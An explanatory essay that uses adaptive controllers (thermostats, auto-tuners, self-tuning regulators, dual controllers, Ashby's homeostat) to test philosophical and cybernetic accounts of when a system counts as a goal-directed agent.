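# When does a self-tuning system become a goal-directed agent?

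## Feedback, self-tuning and dual control explained

A self-tuning controller is a device or program that regulates a quantity, such as a reactor's temperature or a ship's heading, and adjusts its own settings from measurements while it runs. Engineers began building these controllers for aircraft in the 1950s, and manufacturers have sold them for general industrial use since the early 1980s. Some also disturb the process they control, record how it responds, and use that record to compute better settings.

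An agent is something that pursues a goal, and behaviour is *goal-directed* when it occurs because of the outcome it tends to bring about. It can be hard to tell whether behaviour meets this definition. Water runs downhill and ends up in the sea, but few people would say that it runs downhill because that leads to the sea. Cyberneticists, philosophers and biologists disagree about whether a thermostat turns on a furnace because that warms the room. *Instrumental behaviour* seeks something, such as information, resources or continued operation, as a means to a further goal. For example, a driver who studies a map before setting off is seeking information in order to reach a destination.

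The question matters in practice because of instrumental behaviour, which is behaviour that serves as a means to some other end. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, worry that a system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to gather information, acquire resources and keep itself running, even if nobody asked for that. Such systems are usually too large for anyone to follow in detail. An engineer can write out the whole mechanism of a self-tuning controller on a page, and some of these controllers already experiment on their surroundings. If it is unclear whether even a machine this small seeks information as a means to an end, confident verdicts about larger systems seem premature.

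### Fixed feedback and a plant it cannot control

Control engineers call the process under control the *plant*. In a house with a thermostat, the plant is the house together with its furnace. The *reference* is the value that the controller should bring about, here the temperature set on the dial, and the *control law* is the rule that turns measurements into control inputs. A thermostat's simple control law turns the furnace on if the room is colder than the reference and off if the room is warmer. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with an example in which the outside air stays at 50°F and the dial setting rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65°F, stops until the room has cooled to slightly below 65°F, and then repeats the cycle.

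This is *negative feedback*, in which the controller receives the measured output and makes a correction that opposes the error. If two wires were swapped, the same components would heat a room that was already too hot.

A fixed control law can work despite considerable ignorance about the plant. In the same chapter's model of a car's cruise control, one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope takes off 5 mph. A controller that sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, without using the speedometer, lets the car slow from 65 to 60 mph on that slope. A feedback controller that multiplies the speed error by 10 to get the throttle angle cuts the loss to about 0.05 mph, but leaves a steady error of about 0.6 mph on level ground. If the engine then deteriorates so that a degree of throttle adds only 5 mph, the car's speed on level ground drops only from about 64.4 to 63.7 mph, with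 no change to the controller.

There are limits, though, and Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, illustrates them with one small plant. Karl Johan Åström, a control engineer at Lund, helped to develop several of the machines described below. His plant is an integrator, meaning that it accumulates its inputs, as a tank accumulates water, and nobody knows the sign of its response. Imagine a tank with a valve command that might fill it or might drain it. If y is the deviation of the level from the reference, u the command and v random noise, then

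y(t+1) = y(t) + b u(t) + v(t),

where b may be positive or negative. Try the fixed law u(t) = −k y(t). The deviation becomes (1 − bk) y(t) plus noise, which shrinks only if bk lies between 0 and 2. So k must have the same sign as b. With k = 0.5, the deviation halves at each step if b is 1 and grows by half at each step if b is −1. No single k serves for both, and a larger k only makes the wrong case worse. Åström's general condition is that strong fixed feedback needs the phase of the plant's response, roughly its timing relative to the input, to be uncertain by less than 90 degrees. A reversed sign shifts it by 180.

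### Settings from a table, a test or an error

One remedy, called *gain scheduling*, is to store several sets of gains (the multipliers in the control law) and switch between them. An autopilot can measure airspeed and altitude, then look up in a table the gains that engineers worked out beforehand for those conditions. This works quickly because the machine has nothing to estimate. More ambitious adaptive autopilots had a troubled record, including the 1967 crash of an X-15 research aircraft, and Dumont and Huzmezan report in *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* that gain scheduling eventually solved the flight-control problem. However, Åström (1982) points out in *Plenary Lecture at the 8th IFAC World Congress, August 24-28, 1981* that no feedback corrects a wrong entry in the table. For the tank with the mystery valve, a schedule helps only if some gauge reveals which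 way the valve works.

The *relay auto-tuner* gets its settings by experiment. An older manual method, which Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942, had an engineer turn up the gain of a simple controller until the loop just sustained an oscillation. The gain at that point is the *critical gain*, and standard rules convert it, together with the period of the oscillation, into good working settings. Keeping the oscillation to a safe size is hard, however. The procedure that Åström and Hägglund (1984), in *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*, describe generates its own test signal, and a relay does the job. During tuning, the relay takes the controller's place and applies an input of +d or −d according to the sign of the error. Because the plant responds late, the output overshoots before each reversal takes effect, and the loop settles into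 a steady oscillation. The tuner reads off its period and its amplitude a, and computes the critical gain as

k_c = 4d/(πa).

The formula works because a square wave of height d contains a sine wave of height 4d/π at the same frequency, and most plants smooth away the rest. The plant therefore turns a sine wave of height 4d/π into one of height a, so its gain at that frequency is πa/4d. The critical gain is the reciprocal, 4d/πa. If a relay with d = 1 produces an oscillation with a = 0.5, the critical gain is about 2.5, and the Ziegler–Nichols rule for the simplest kind of controller sets the working gain at half that.

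The experiment takes little computation. It is enough to time the intervals between zero-crossings and compare peaks, and Åström reports that more sophisticated estimators gained little in practice. The test signal is nearly ideal because the plant's own delay fixes its frequency, and its energy is concentrated where the tuner needs information. After the test, the tuner switches to an ordinary controller with fixed gains, which runs until an operator or an automatic diagnosis triggers another test. *Relay feedback auto-tuning of process controllers*, by Hang, Åström and Wang, reports more than 15 years of successful industrial use.

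A *model-reference* system adjusts itself continuously. Its designers build in a model of how the plant ought to respond to commands, and the adjustment mechanism works on the difference e between the plant's actual output and the model's output. The original version, from a group under Whitaker at MIT in the late 1950s, changes each adjustable parameter θ by the *MIT rule*:

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ.

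Here ∂e/∂θ measures how much the error changes when the parameter changes, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule moves θ in the direction that lowers the squared error. The slope of ½e² with respect to θ is e ∂e/∂θ, so moving θ against that slope should make the error smaller.

The rule is not guaranteed to reduce the error, because it relies on an assumption about the plant. In the simplest case, which Dumont and Huzmezan work through, the plant multiplies its input by an unknown number k, the model multiplies it by a known k₀, and the controller scales the command r by θ. The error is then (kθ − k₀)r, and its derivative with respect to θ is kr. Because k is unknown, designers fold it into γ, but to do that they must know its sign. If they get the sign wrong, the rule increases the error and θ diverges. Even with the right sign, the rule can destabilise a loop. Annaswamy and Fradkov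 (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe how engineers found that this happened when the adjustment lagged too far behind the error, and how later designers turned to adjustment laws derived from stability theory.

### Estimating the plant while controlling it

The *self-tuning regulator* does automatically what a careful engineer would do by hand. At every sampling step it estimates the plant's parameters from the data so far and then redesigns the control law to suit them. The usual estimator is *recursive least squares*, which keeps the parameter values that would have predicted past outputs with the smallest total squared error. If the vector x holds the recent inputs and outputs on which the prediction depends, the update, as Dumont and Huzmezan give it, is

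θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + K(t+1) [y(t+1) − xᵀ(t+1) θ̂(t)]

K(t+1) = P(t) x(t+1) / [λ + xᵀ(t+1) P(t) x(t+1)]

P(t+1) = (1/λ) [P(t) − P(t) x(t+1) xᵀ(t+1) P(t) / (λ + xᵀ(t+1) P(t) x(t+1))].

The bracket in the top line is the prediction error, and K determines how far the estimate θ̂ moves in response. P measures how uncertain the estimate is, and the estimate moves less when that uncertainty is low. The factor λ, which is at most 1, discounts old data in case the plant drifts.

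In the tank example, suppose that b is really −1, that the regulator starts with an estimate of 0.5, that P and λ are both 1, and that there is no noise. The level is 1 unit too high, so the regulator applies u = −y/b̂ = −2, which would remove the deviation if the estimate were right. But the valve works backwards, and the deviation rises to 3. The estimator had predicted a change of −1, and the measured change is +2. Its gain K is −0.4, so the estimate moves from 0.5 to −0.7, which has the correct sign. The next input, 4.29, takes the deviation to −1.29 and the estimate to −0.94, and the input after that leaves a deviation of 0.09. The regulator has nearly removed the deviation in three steps despite starting with the wrong sign, whereas no fixed k works for both signs of b.

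The calculation u = −y/b̂ treats the estimate as if it were the true value, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*. The regulator computes the uncertainty P and uses it to update the estimate, but not to choose the input. An estimate near zero therefore makes the input enormous, even if the estimate is very uncertain. Good control can also make the estimates less reliable. While the plant stays at the reference, the measurements carry almost no information, but the regulator keeps discounting old data, so P grows by a factor of 1/λ at each step. With λ = 0.95, P grows about 170-fold in a hundred such steps, after which a little noise can change the estimates drastically.

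Feedback can also make parameters impossible to identify. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of the plant y(t) = a y(t−1) + b u(t−1) plus noise, controlled by u = −ky. Adding any number α to b and αk to a leaves the predictions unchanged, so data from that loop can never identify the true pair. The standard remedy is *persistent excitation*, which means enough continuing variation in the input for the estimator to separate all the parameters. For two parameters, a single sine wave is enough. If ordinary operation does not provide this variation, engineers add a test signal.

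Even so, the self-tuning regulator performs well, sometimes better than its assumptions justify. A version by Åström and Björn Wittenmark, about 35 lines of code by Åström's count, estimates a model that leaves out part of the noise. If the estimates converge, they can still give the control law that a designer with the full model would choose. In 1973, a self-tuning regulator on a computer in Lund controlled an ore crusher 1,400 km away in Kiruna over a telephone line and raised production by 15%. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989) lists a range of commercial products, including more than 4,000 dialysis systems with an adaptive controller. Nearly all the algorithms in use at the time relied on certainty equivalence.

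The *dual controller* drops that assumption. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed it in 1960, on the principle that control should be "directing as well as investigating". Every input moves the plant and also changes how much later measurements will reveal about it. This second consequence is the *dual effect*. In the tank example, the mistaken input of −2 allowed the estimator to learn the sign of the valve, whereas an input of zero would have given it no information. A self-tuning regulator's inputs have the dual effect too, but its control law ignores this. A dual controller keeps a probability distribution over the plant's parameters and picks the input with the lowest expected cost over many future steps. Better knowledge lowers later costs, so the controller sometimes picks an input that makes control worse now. Engineers call such inputs *probing*. Uncertainty can also make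 the controller act more gently, an opposite tendency called *caution*.

In a simulation by Åström, the integrator's gain varies tenfold and changes sign halfway through. The dual controller keeps the plant under control and starts probing well before the sign changes. The calculation is feasible only for very simple plants, but approximate versions exist. Dumont and Huzmezan describe an industrial trial in which one of these controlled coat weight and increased probing brought a benefit. Controllers that decide to experiment based on their own calculations are still rare outside research, although many standard products run experiments when an operator presses a button.

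### The dispute over the word "adaptive"

Control engineers tried for decades without settling where tuning ends and something richer begins. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the earliest engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Rival definitions soon followed, differing over what adapts, in response to what, how quickly and from whose viewpoint. In 1961 John Truxal suggested that an adaptive system is any physical system designed from an adaptive viewpoint, which implies that two identical machines could differ in adaptiveness because their designers had thought about them differently. In 1973 a committee of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, proposed a new vocabulary of "self-organizing" and "learning" control systems, but the field largely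 ignored it. In their textbook, Åström and Wittenmark settled for a pragmatic definition of an adaptive controller as one with adjustable parameters and a mechanism for adjusting them.

The formula does not settle whether gain scheduling is adaptive. The scheduled autopilot seems to qualify, since it has adjustable parameters and a mechanism for adjusting them. But in his 1981 lecture Åström reported a controversy over this case, because the parameters change without any feedback on whether the change helped. George Zames offered a different test in 1996, which Dumont and Huzmezan quote: a non-adaptive controller uses only information available beforehand, while an adaptive one also uses information that arrives later. This excludes the autopilot if the relevant information is the contents of its table. A thermostat's temperature readings also arrive later, so the test excludes thermostats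 only if it counts information about how the plant works and ignores information about the plant's current state. However, an explanatory page from NECSI, a complex-systems institute, calls a thermostat with its furnace both goal-seeking and adaptive, since the furnace's running time changes with the weather.

In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum published a control law that stabilises plants of unknown sign without estimating anything. The controller multiplies the output y by θ² cos θ, where θ is an internal variable that grows at the rate y². As long as the output is away from zero, θ keeps growing, and the gain swings between positive and negative values in ever wider sweeps. Eventually the gain reaches a value that brings the output to zero, and θ stops growing. In a simulation that Åström shows, the controller starts with the wrong sign and recovers, although he warns that the method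 can produce violent control actions. θ can be described as a parameter that a mechanism adjusts or as part of the state of one fixed nonlinear law, and the equations are the same either way. Åström similarly notes that the mathematics of the dual controller treats the plant's parameters and its other changing quantities alike.

Anyone who proposes that a system becomes goal-directed when it begins to change its own parameters has to say which variables count as parameters. The engineers' experience suggests that we may not be able to tell which do from the physical machine alone.

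### Six test machines

Six machines make good test cases for theories of agency, five of them from the ladder above. The sixth is a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its internal activity back into itself at the next step and so has a memory. Its designers train it to control many different plants and then freeze its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. After that, only its memory changes, but that can be enough for it to respond to a new plant. The table also shows how each machine would fare on the tank with the unknown valve.

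| Machine | What changes while it runs | How it disturbs the plant to get information | Result on the unknown-sign integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only the on/off output | It does not | Fails for one of the two signs |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | Gains, from a table | It does not | Works only if a measured variable reveals the sign |
| Relay auto-tuner | Gains, after each test | Forced oscillation, usually at an operator's request | Fails for one of the two signs |
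| Self-tuning regulator | Parameter estimates and control law | Only if engineers add a test signal | Can recover from a wrong first guess |
| Dual controller | Probability distribution over the plant's parameters | Probing, when the expected benefit exceeds the cost | Recovers, and can probe for the sign |
| Recurrent network with frozen weights | Internal memory | Depends on what training produced | Depends on whether training included both signs |

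The auto-tuner's failure may be surprising, since its experiment is the most conspicuous of the six. Its relay pushes against the error, but on a plant with a reversed sign that push increases the error. The output moves steadily away from the setpoint instead of oscillating, so the tuner has no amplitude or period to measure. The experiment can measure how strongly and how late a plant responds only if the person who installed the relay already knew the direction of the response.

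## Two views on which tuning makes no difference

Two schools of thought deny, for opposite reasons, that agency begins partway through the series of six test machines, ordered from least to most sophisticated. Many cyberneticists think that even the thermostat has a purpose, because it corrects errors, and that the later machines pursue their purposes more skilfully. Some theoretical biologists and philosophers think that a system has goals of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence, and therefore that none of the six has any and no amount of tuning would supply them.

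### Purpose as negative feedback

The cybernetic view dates from the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a classification of behaviour that covers both animals and machines. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the difference between the current state of affairs and an intended one.

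Rosenblueth and his co-authors study only an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately leave out its internal structure. This nearly rules out using tuning to decide whether a system is goal-directed, because an observer can see that a controller copes with a changed plant but not whether it re-estimated the plant's parameters, looked up new gains in a table, or had a good enough fixed law from the start.

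The classification first divides behaviour into *active*, where the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and *passive*, where the energy comes from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if feedback from the goal keeps correcting the movement while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any correction could reach the muscles. Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it relies on a forecast. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two forecasts,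 one for the target and one for the stone.

The three authors denied that all machines are purposeful. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its hands don't move towards a particular final condition. A gun can serve its user's purpose, but the user can also fire it at random. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful because it steers by its error relative to the target.

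In this scheme, tuning can help a machine reach its goal but doesn't give it the goal. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots in wider and wider swings and misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with a diseased cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more violently as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. The patient was certainly trying to drink. By the same reasoning, the machine had the goal of reaching the light before anyone adjusted its gains.

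### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked nearly every definition in the article. Some of his objections are minor. For example, the article defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor observes that a motionless object then "behaves" whenever the things around it move. This objection matters little, because a motionless object supplies no energy and so does not count as active.

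The complaint about the word "correlation" is more serious. The 1943 article never defines it. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and every process ends with its object in some relation to something. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a thesis on the history of these debates, recounts two of Taylor's counterexamples. Under the definition, a roulette wheel is purposeful if someone adds a weight to it, and so is a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January.

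Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle and the weighted roulette as examples. They still held that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", not from speculation about the object's insides. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls is steering.

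They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose to replace theirs. Taylor conceded this in a rejoinder and supplied one, which says that purposive behaviour arises from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. Taylor used "desire" and "belief" very broadly. For example, if a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

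The broken clock seems to refute only the wording about final conditions. If someone sets the clock back an hour on New Year's Eve, it still breaks down at the same moment, but with its hands at eleven, and nothing in it counteracts the change. A torpedo, by contrast, turns when its target turns. The example therefore does not refute the definition in terms of feedback.

The weighted wheel is harder to dismiss, because it swings back if you nudge it. But it has no energy source of its own. Gravity pushes the wheel directly, whereas in a torpedo a weak signal directs a powerful motor. The original scheme excluded the wheel for this reason, since it counted only active behaviour as purposeful, and Rosenblueth and Wiener arguably lost their best answer to the example when they accepted that passive behaviour could be purposeful too. One may still doubt that a motor should make so much difference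 to whether something has a purpose.

Taylor's alternative also has problems. If a man can believe something about a chair without ever having considered it, it is hard to see why a self-tuning regulator does not believe that a valve works backwards when it stores a negative estimate of the valve's response and chooses its inputs accordingly. Only the requirement of desire would then exclude machines, and Taylor stretched the meaning of "desire" as far as that of "belief".

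Another objection to the 1943 text does hold. If a goal is an outside object that emits signals, nobody can have the goal of finding something that is not there. Nahas traces this objection to the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who pointed out decades before Taylor that a person can look for a pin in a room that contains no pins.

### The goal as a reference signal

William Powers placed the goal inside the system. His *perceptual control theory* holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions in preferred states. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) argues that psychologists had misread engineers' diagrams of control systems, because a control system controls its input, not its output.

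The cruise control from the textbook example illustrates this. With the dial at 65 mph, a 1% slope lowers the speedometer reading only from about 64.36 to 64.31 mph, while the throttle angle rises from about 6.44 to 6.93 degrees. The controller's output changes by nearly 8%, which keeps the change in its input below 0.1%. The controller holds the reading steady even when the reading is wrong. If the speedometer reads 10% too high, the reading still stays at about 64 mph, and the car travels at less than 59.

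So the goal is the value that the system compares its perceptions with, which Powers calls the reference signal. A person hunting for a pin has such a reference whether or not the room contains a pin. The account also answers Taylor's worry that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without relying on human purposes. When a car on cruise control climbs a hill, it opens its throttle further, burns more petrol and makes more noise, but its speed hardly changes. An observer can discover from this that the car controls its speed, without asking its owner. However, a reference signal is part of a system's internal structure, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to avoid speculating about when recognising purpose.

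Powers says less about whose goal it is. Engineers draw the reference as an input because people set it from outside. In an organism, Powers writes, processes inside the body set the reference, and "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." Psychologists often ask a subject to keep a cursor on a mark. The subject could just as well keep it an inch to the left, and the experimenter could then only stop and persuade the subject to do otherwise. A cruise control can't choose a different reference in this way. Powers thought a mechanism could have purposes, since an earlier book, *The Control of Perception*, describes a mechanism in behaviour that is "capable of having inner purposes in the full humanistic sense". The test is whether the system sets its own reference. A self-tuning regulator revises its estimates and gains but leaves the reference where the engineer put it.

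Perry would have disagreed that tuning is irrelevant. *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* defines purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Perry knew of thermostats and granted that their responses yield a constant result, but saw no reason to say that the responses occur *for the sake of* that result. Nahas explains that Perry thought we can speak of means and ends only where there is learning. An animal learns by trying one act after another and keeping the one that works, and a "higher propensity" both drives the attempts and determines what counts as success. The self-tuning regulator is closer to this than the thermostat, because it discards a control law when the data count against it. But it calculates the replacement from a model instead of trying alternatives and keeping the one that succeeds.

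### Goals that come from staying alive

The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that cyberneticists confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo, for example, serves a navy's purposes. Nahas builds on this to argue that an artifact has a purpose only because some maker or user has purposes, so some being must have purposes that do not come from anyone else's use of it.

The usual candidate is a living organism, and the usual explanation starts from *autopoiesis*, or self-production, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell's chemistry makes the enzymes and membrane that the chemistry itself depends on. The cell is also *precarious*, meaning that its parts decay and it falls apart unless its own activity keeps replacing them. Defenders of the view derive a norm from these two facts, meaning a standard by which things can go well or badly. Some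 conditions allow the cell to keep producing itself and others do not, so sugar is good for a bacterium and acid may be bad for it, whatever any observer thinks.

This norm is crude, because any cell that is still alive fully meets it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who works in this tradition, therefore added a second requirement, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system detects when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and acts before it reaches them. Things can go better or worse for a system while it is alive only if it is adaptive.

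López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, distinguish four properties that other writers often conflate. *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible. *Goal-directedness* means that its activity favours keeping it viable. *Agency* begins when the system anticipates possible futures and uses them to selectively adjust how it interacts with its environment. *Open-endedness* is the further ability to rebuild the variables and norms that define its future viability. They think that stability alone shows very little, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable. They care about where the norm comes from, which in a thermostat is a user or designer.

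If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 65°F to 40°F, a room at 65°F goes from exactly right to far too warm, but the thermostat itself is no better or worse off. A bacterium is different because no adjustment to it could make starvation good for it.

The fact that a designer gave a machine its goal does not by itself show that the goal isn't the machine's own. The subject in the cursor experiment got the goal from the experimenter, children get many of their goals from their parents, and organisms got their need for food from natural selection. A better reason to deny that the goal is the machine's own is that nothing about the machine depends on whether the goal is met. But a stake in survival does not seem to be quite the right condition, because people also have goals that work against their survival, and a hunger striker's goal is surely the striker's own. Nahas suggests that agents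 pursue a whole way of life, which is broader than staying alive. This fits people better, but it makes it less obvious why only a living thing could qualify.

### A robot that must recharge

A warehouse robot might carry boxes and drive to a charging dock when its battery falls to 20%. It stops running if it can't recharge, so its behavior may seem to be subject to a norm of survival.

But suppose the robot fails to reach the dock. It stops in an aisle with its chassis, wiring and program intact, and when somebody plugs it in a week later, it carries on as before. It needs power to run, but it doesn't have to keep running to stay intact. A starving cell breaks down, because its own activity was what replaced its decaying parts. Dormant spores blur the contrast somewhat, since some bacteria can shut down for years and then revive, but only a working cell can make a spore. The 20% threshold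 is also an engineer's choice. If the engineer changes it to zero, the robot will run its battery flat, and nothing in it will work against the change.

If the robot is given a self-tuning regulator whose estimates are stored in memory that loses its contents without power, recharging preserves estimates that would otherwise be lost. Even without a battery to recharge, a regulator that discounts old data has to keep renewing its estimates, which is a kind of upkeep. However, it renews only the estimates, not the processor that calculates them or the memory that stores them, and it keeps calculating at the same rate when the estimates are worthless.

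The robot would have to make and replace its own motors, circuits and batteries to fully meet the requirement. Even with a fixed control law, such a robot would have a better claim to goals of its own than the most refined dual controller. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not rule out such machines. They treat internally grounded purpose as one diagnostic among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

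This view explains why a goal might belong to a system much better than it predicts what the system will do. The warehouse robot drives to the dock whether or not the goal of recharging is its own, and if another robot is in the way, it will go around or wait. Knowing that the robot does not produce itself is almost no help in predicting how it will behave near an occupied dock.

### Agency as internal control

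A rival account also holds that agency comes from inside a system, but doesn't require the system to produce itself. According to Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, goal-directed behaviour shows *persistence*, meaning that the object returns to its trajectory after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, meaning that it finds the trajectory from different starting points. Both come from a larger field that surrounds the object and guides it. For example, a dung beetle uses polarised light from the sky to roll its ball away from the dung pile, and when researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not find their way. Even a rock falling down a well counts as minimally goal-directed, with gravity as the guiding field.

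The rock is not an agent, though, because the field that guides it is outside it. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who both move away from the shore. A rip current carries one out, while the other swims out to escape the noise of some children. The second swimmer's wish for quiet, a large-scale pattern of activity in the brain, directs smaller motor centres, which direct the muscles. This swimmer is acting as an agent because both the guiding field and the parts it guides belong to the swimmer. A bacterium that swims up a food gradient is also an agent to some degree, since it controls its own flagellum. A system has more agency when it has more levels of control inside it, and deeper ones.

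The beetle experiment supports less than they suggest. It shows that a beetle needs the sky to hold its course, just as a thermostat needs its thermometer. The beetle could use the same sky to hold a course back towards the dung pile. Something about the beetle makes it go away from the pile, and this seems closer to Powers's reference signal than to an external field.

It is also less clear that tuning makes no difference on their account. In a self-tuning regulator, one part of the machine, the estimator, directs another, the control law. But a field, in their sense, surrounds the thing it guides and is physically larger than it, whereas the estimator and the control law may be two routines on one chip. Tuning adds no agency on a strict reading, which requires such a field, but it adds a little if one level directing another is enough.

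### Verdicts on the six machines

| Machine | Purpose as negative feedback | Goals from self-maintenance | Agency as internal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Purposeful, not predictive | None of its own; the householder sets the dial | Little or none |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | Purposeful, through its flight-control loop and not its table | None of its own; engineers wrote the table | Little; outside conditions select the gains |
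| Relay auto-tuner | Purposeful both before and after tuning | None of its own; it changes its gains, not its parts | Slightly more, if the tuner counts as a level |
| Self-tuning regulator | Purposeful, and predictive if forecasts of the plant count | None of its own; it renews only its estimates | Slightly more, on the same condition |
| Dual controller | Purposeful and predictive over many steps | None of its own; designers chose the cost it minimises | More, if planning directs the lower levels |
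| Recurrent network with frozen weights | Purposeful if it corrects errors; the frozen weights are irrelevant | None of its own; its activity does not maintain its hardware | Depends on the structure that training produced |

Powers contrasts references that users set with references that organisms set for themselves, and the network may not clearly fit either category. If its designers feed it the reference as an input, it is in the same position as the thermostat. But training may instead have built a preferred state into the weights. The reference is then inside the system, as it is in an animal, and users cannot adjust it. Yet the network did not set that reference while running and cannot change it.

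## The view that agency begins when a system adapts to changed effects of its actions

An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane's wings level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps that make it roll. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) considers what would happen if somebody connected the ailerons the wrong way round. After a small disturbance, the autopilot would roll the plane further over and "persist in its wrong action to the very end". Ashby had built a machine, the *homeostat*, that in principle would do better. It would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll became large enough, it would start changing its own connections and continue until the plane flew level.

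Ashby's comparison suggests that a system might become an agent when it changes how it acts because its actions have begun to have different effects. Cyberneticists who attribute purpose to every thermostat would disagree, as would biologists who deny it to any machine that doesn't maintain itself, because both hold that tuning makes no difference to agency. Ashby didn't draw this line himself. He was willing to describe any stable system as goal-seeking, even a pendulum, and he offered the homeostat as a model of how brains learn. But seventy years later, a group of AI researchers proposed a definition of agency very close to this view.

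### The homeostat

Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, moves back if the fire flares up and comes closer if it burns low. Ashby wanted a mechanism that could turn the kitten's behaviour into the cat's without anyone specifying the right behaviour in advance.

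Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's *essential variables* within physiological limits. Blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. He also defined a *step-function* as a variable that stays constant for a time and then jumps to a new value, as the resistance of a fuse does when the fuse blows. Suppose an animal's nervous system contains many step-functions that affect its behaviour, and they jump whenever an essential variable strays too far. Behaviour that lets this happen is then replaced, until the animal behaves in a way that triggers no more jumps. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. As Di Paolo explains in *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (2006), it has two feedback loops, one between the organism and its environment and another from the essential variables to the parameters that shape the organism's behaviour.

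The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and these currents turn the other magnets. A stepping switch in each unit sets the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together offer 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes, and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

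In the simplest demonstration, one unit fed its output back into itself, and Ashby reversed the connection by hand while the machine was running. The magnet swung away, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

Ashby also tested the machine with a complication that nobody had thought of when it was built. He let three units settle, then joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable and went through new settings until it settled again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

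### A definition in terms of cause and effect

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on information. In a controller, it is the control law. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

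Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance is therefore

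pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and choosing left gives it only 0.3. If q falls to 0.1, the two chances change places, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed put but the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25. If both changed at once, right would be best again.

A causal diagram of this situation has a variable for the mouse's choice, one for its position and one for whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of these, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the ice, the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the one for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the right once changes its position but doesn't change any mechanism, whereas making the ice more slippery on every occasion changes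 a mechanism and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change.

An experimenter can find out whether one mechanism responds to another by changing the second, holding all the rest fixed, and watching the first. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese is placed. But the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a means of getting it, so Kenton and colleagues need a way to tell these two responses apart.

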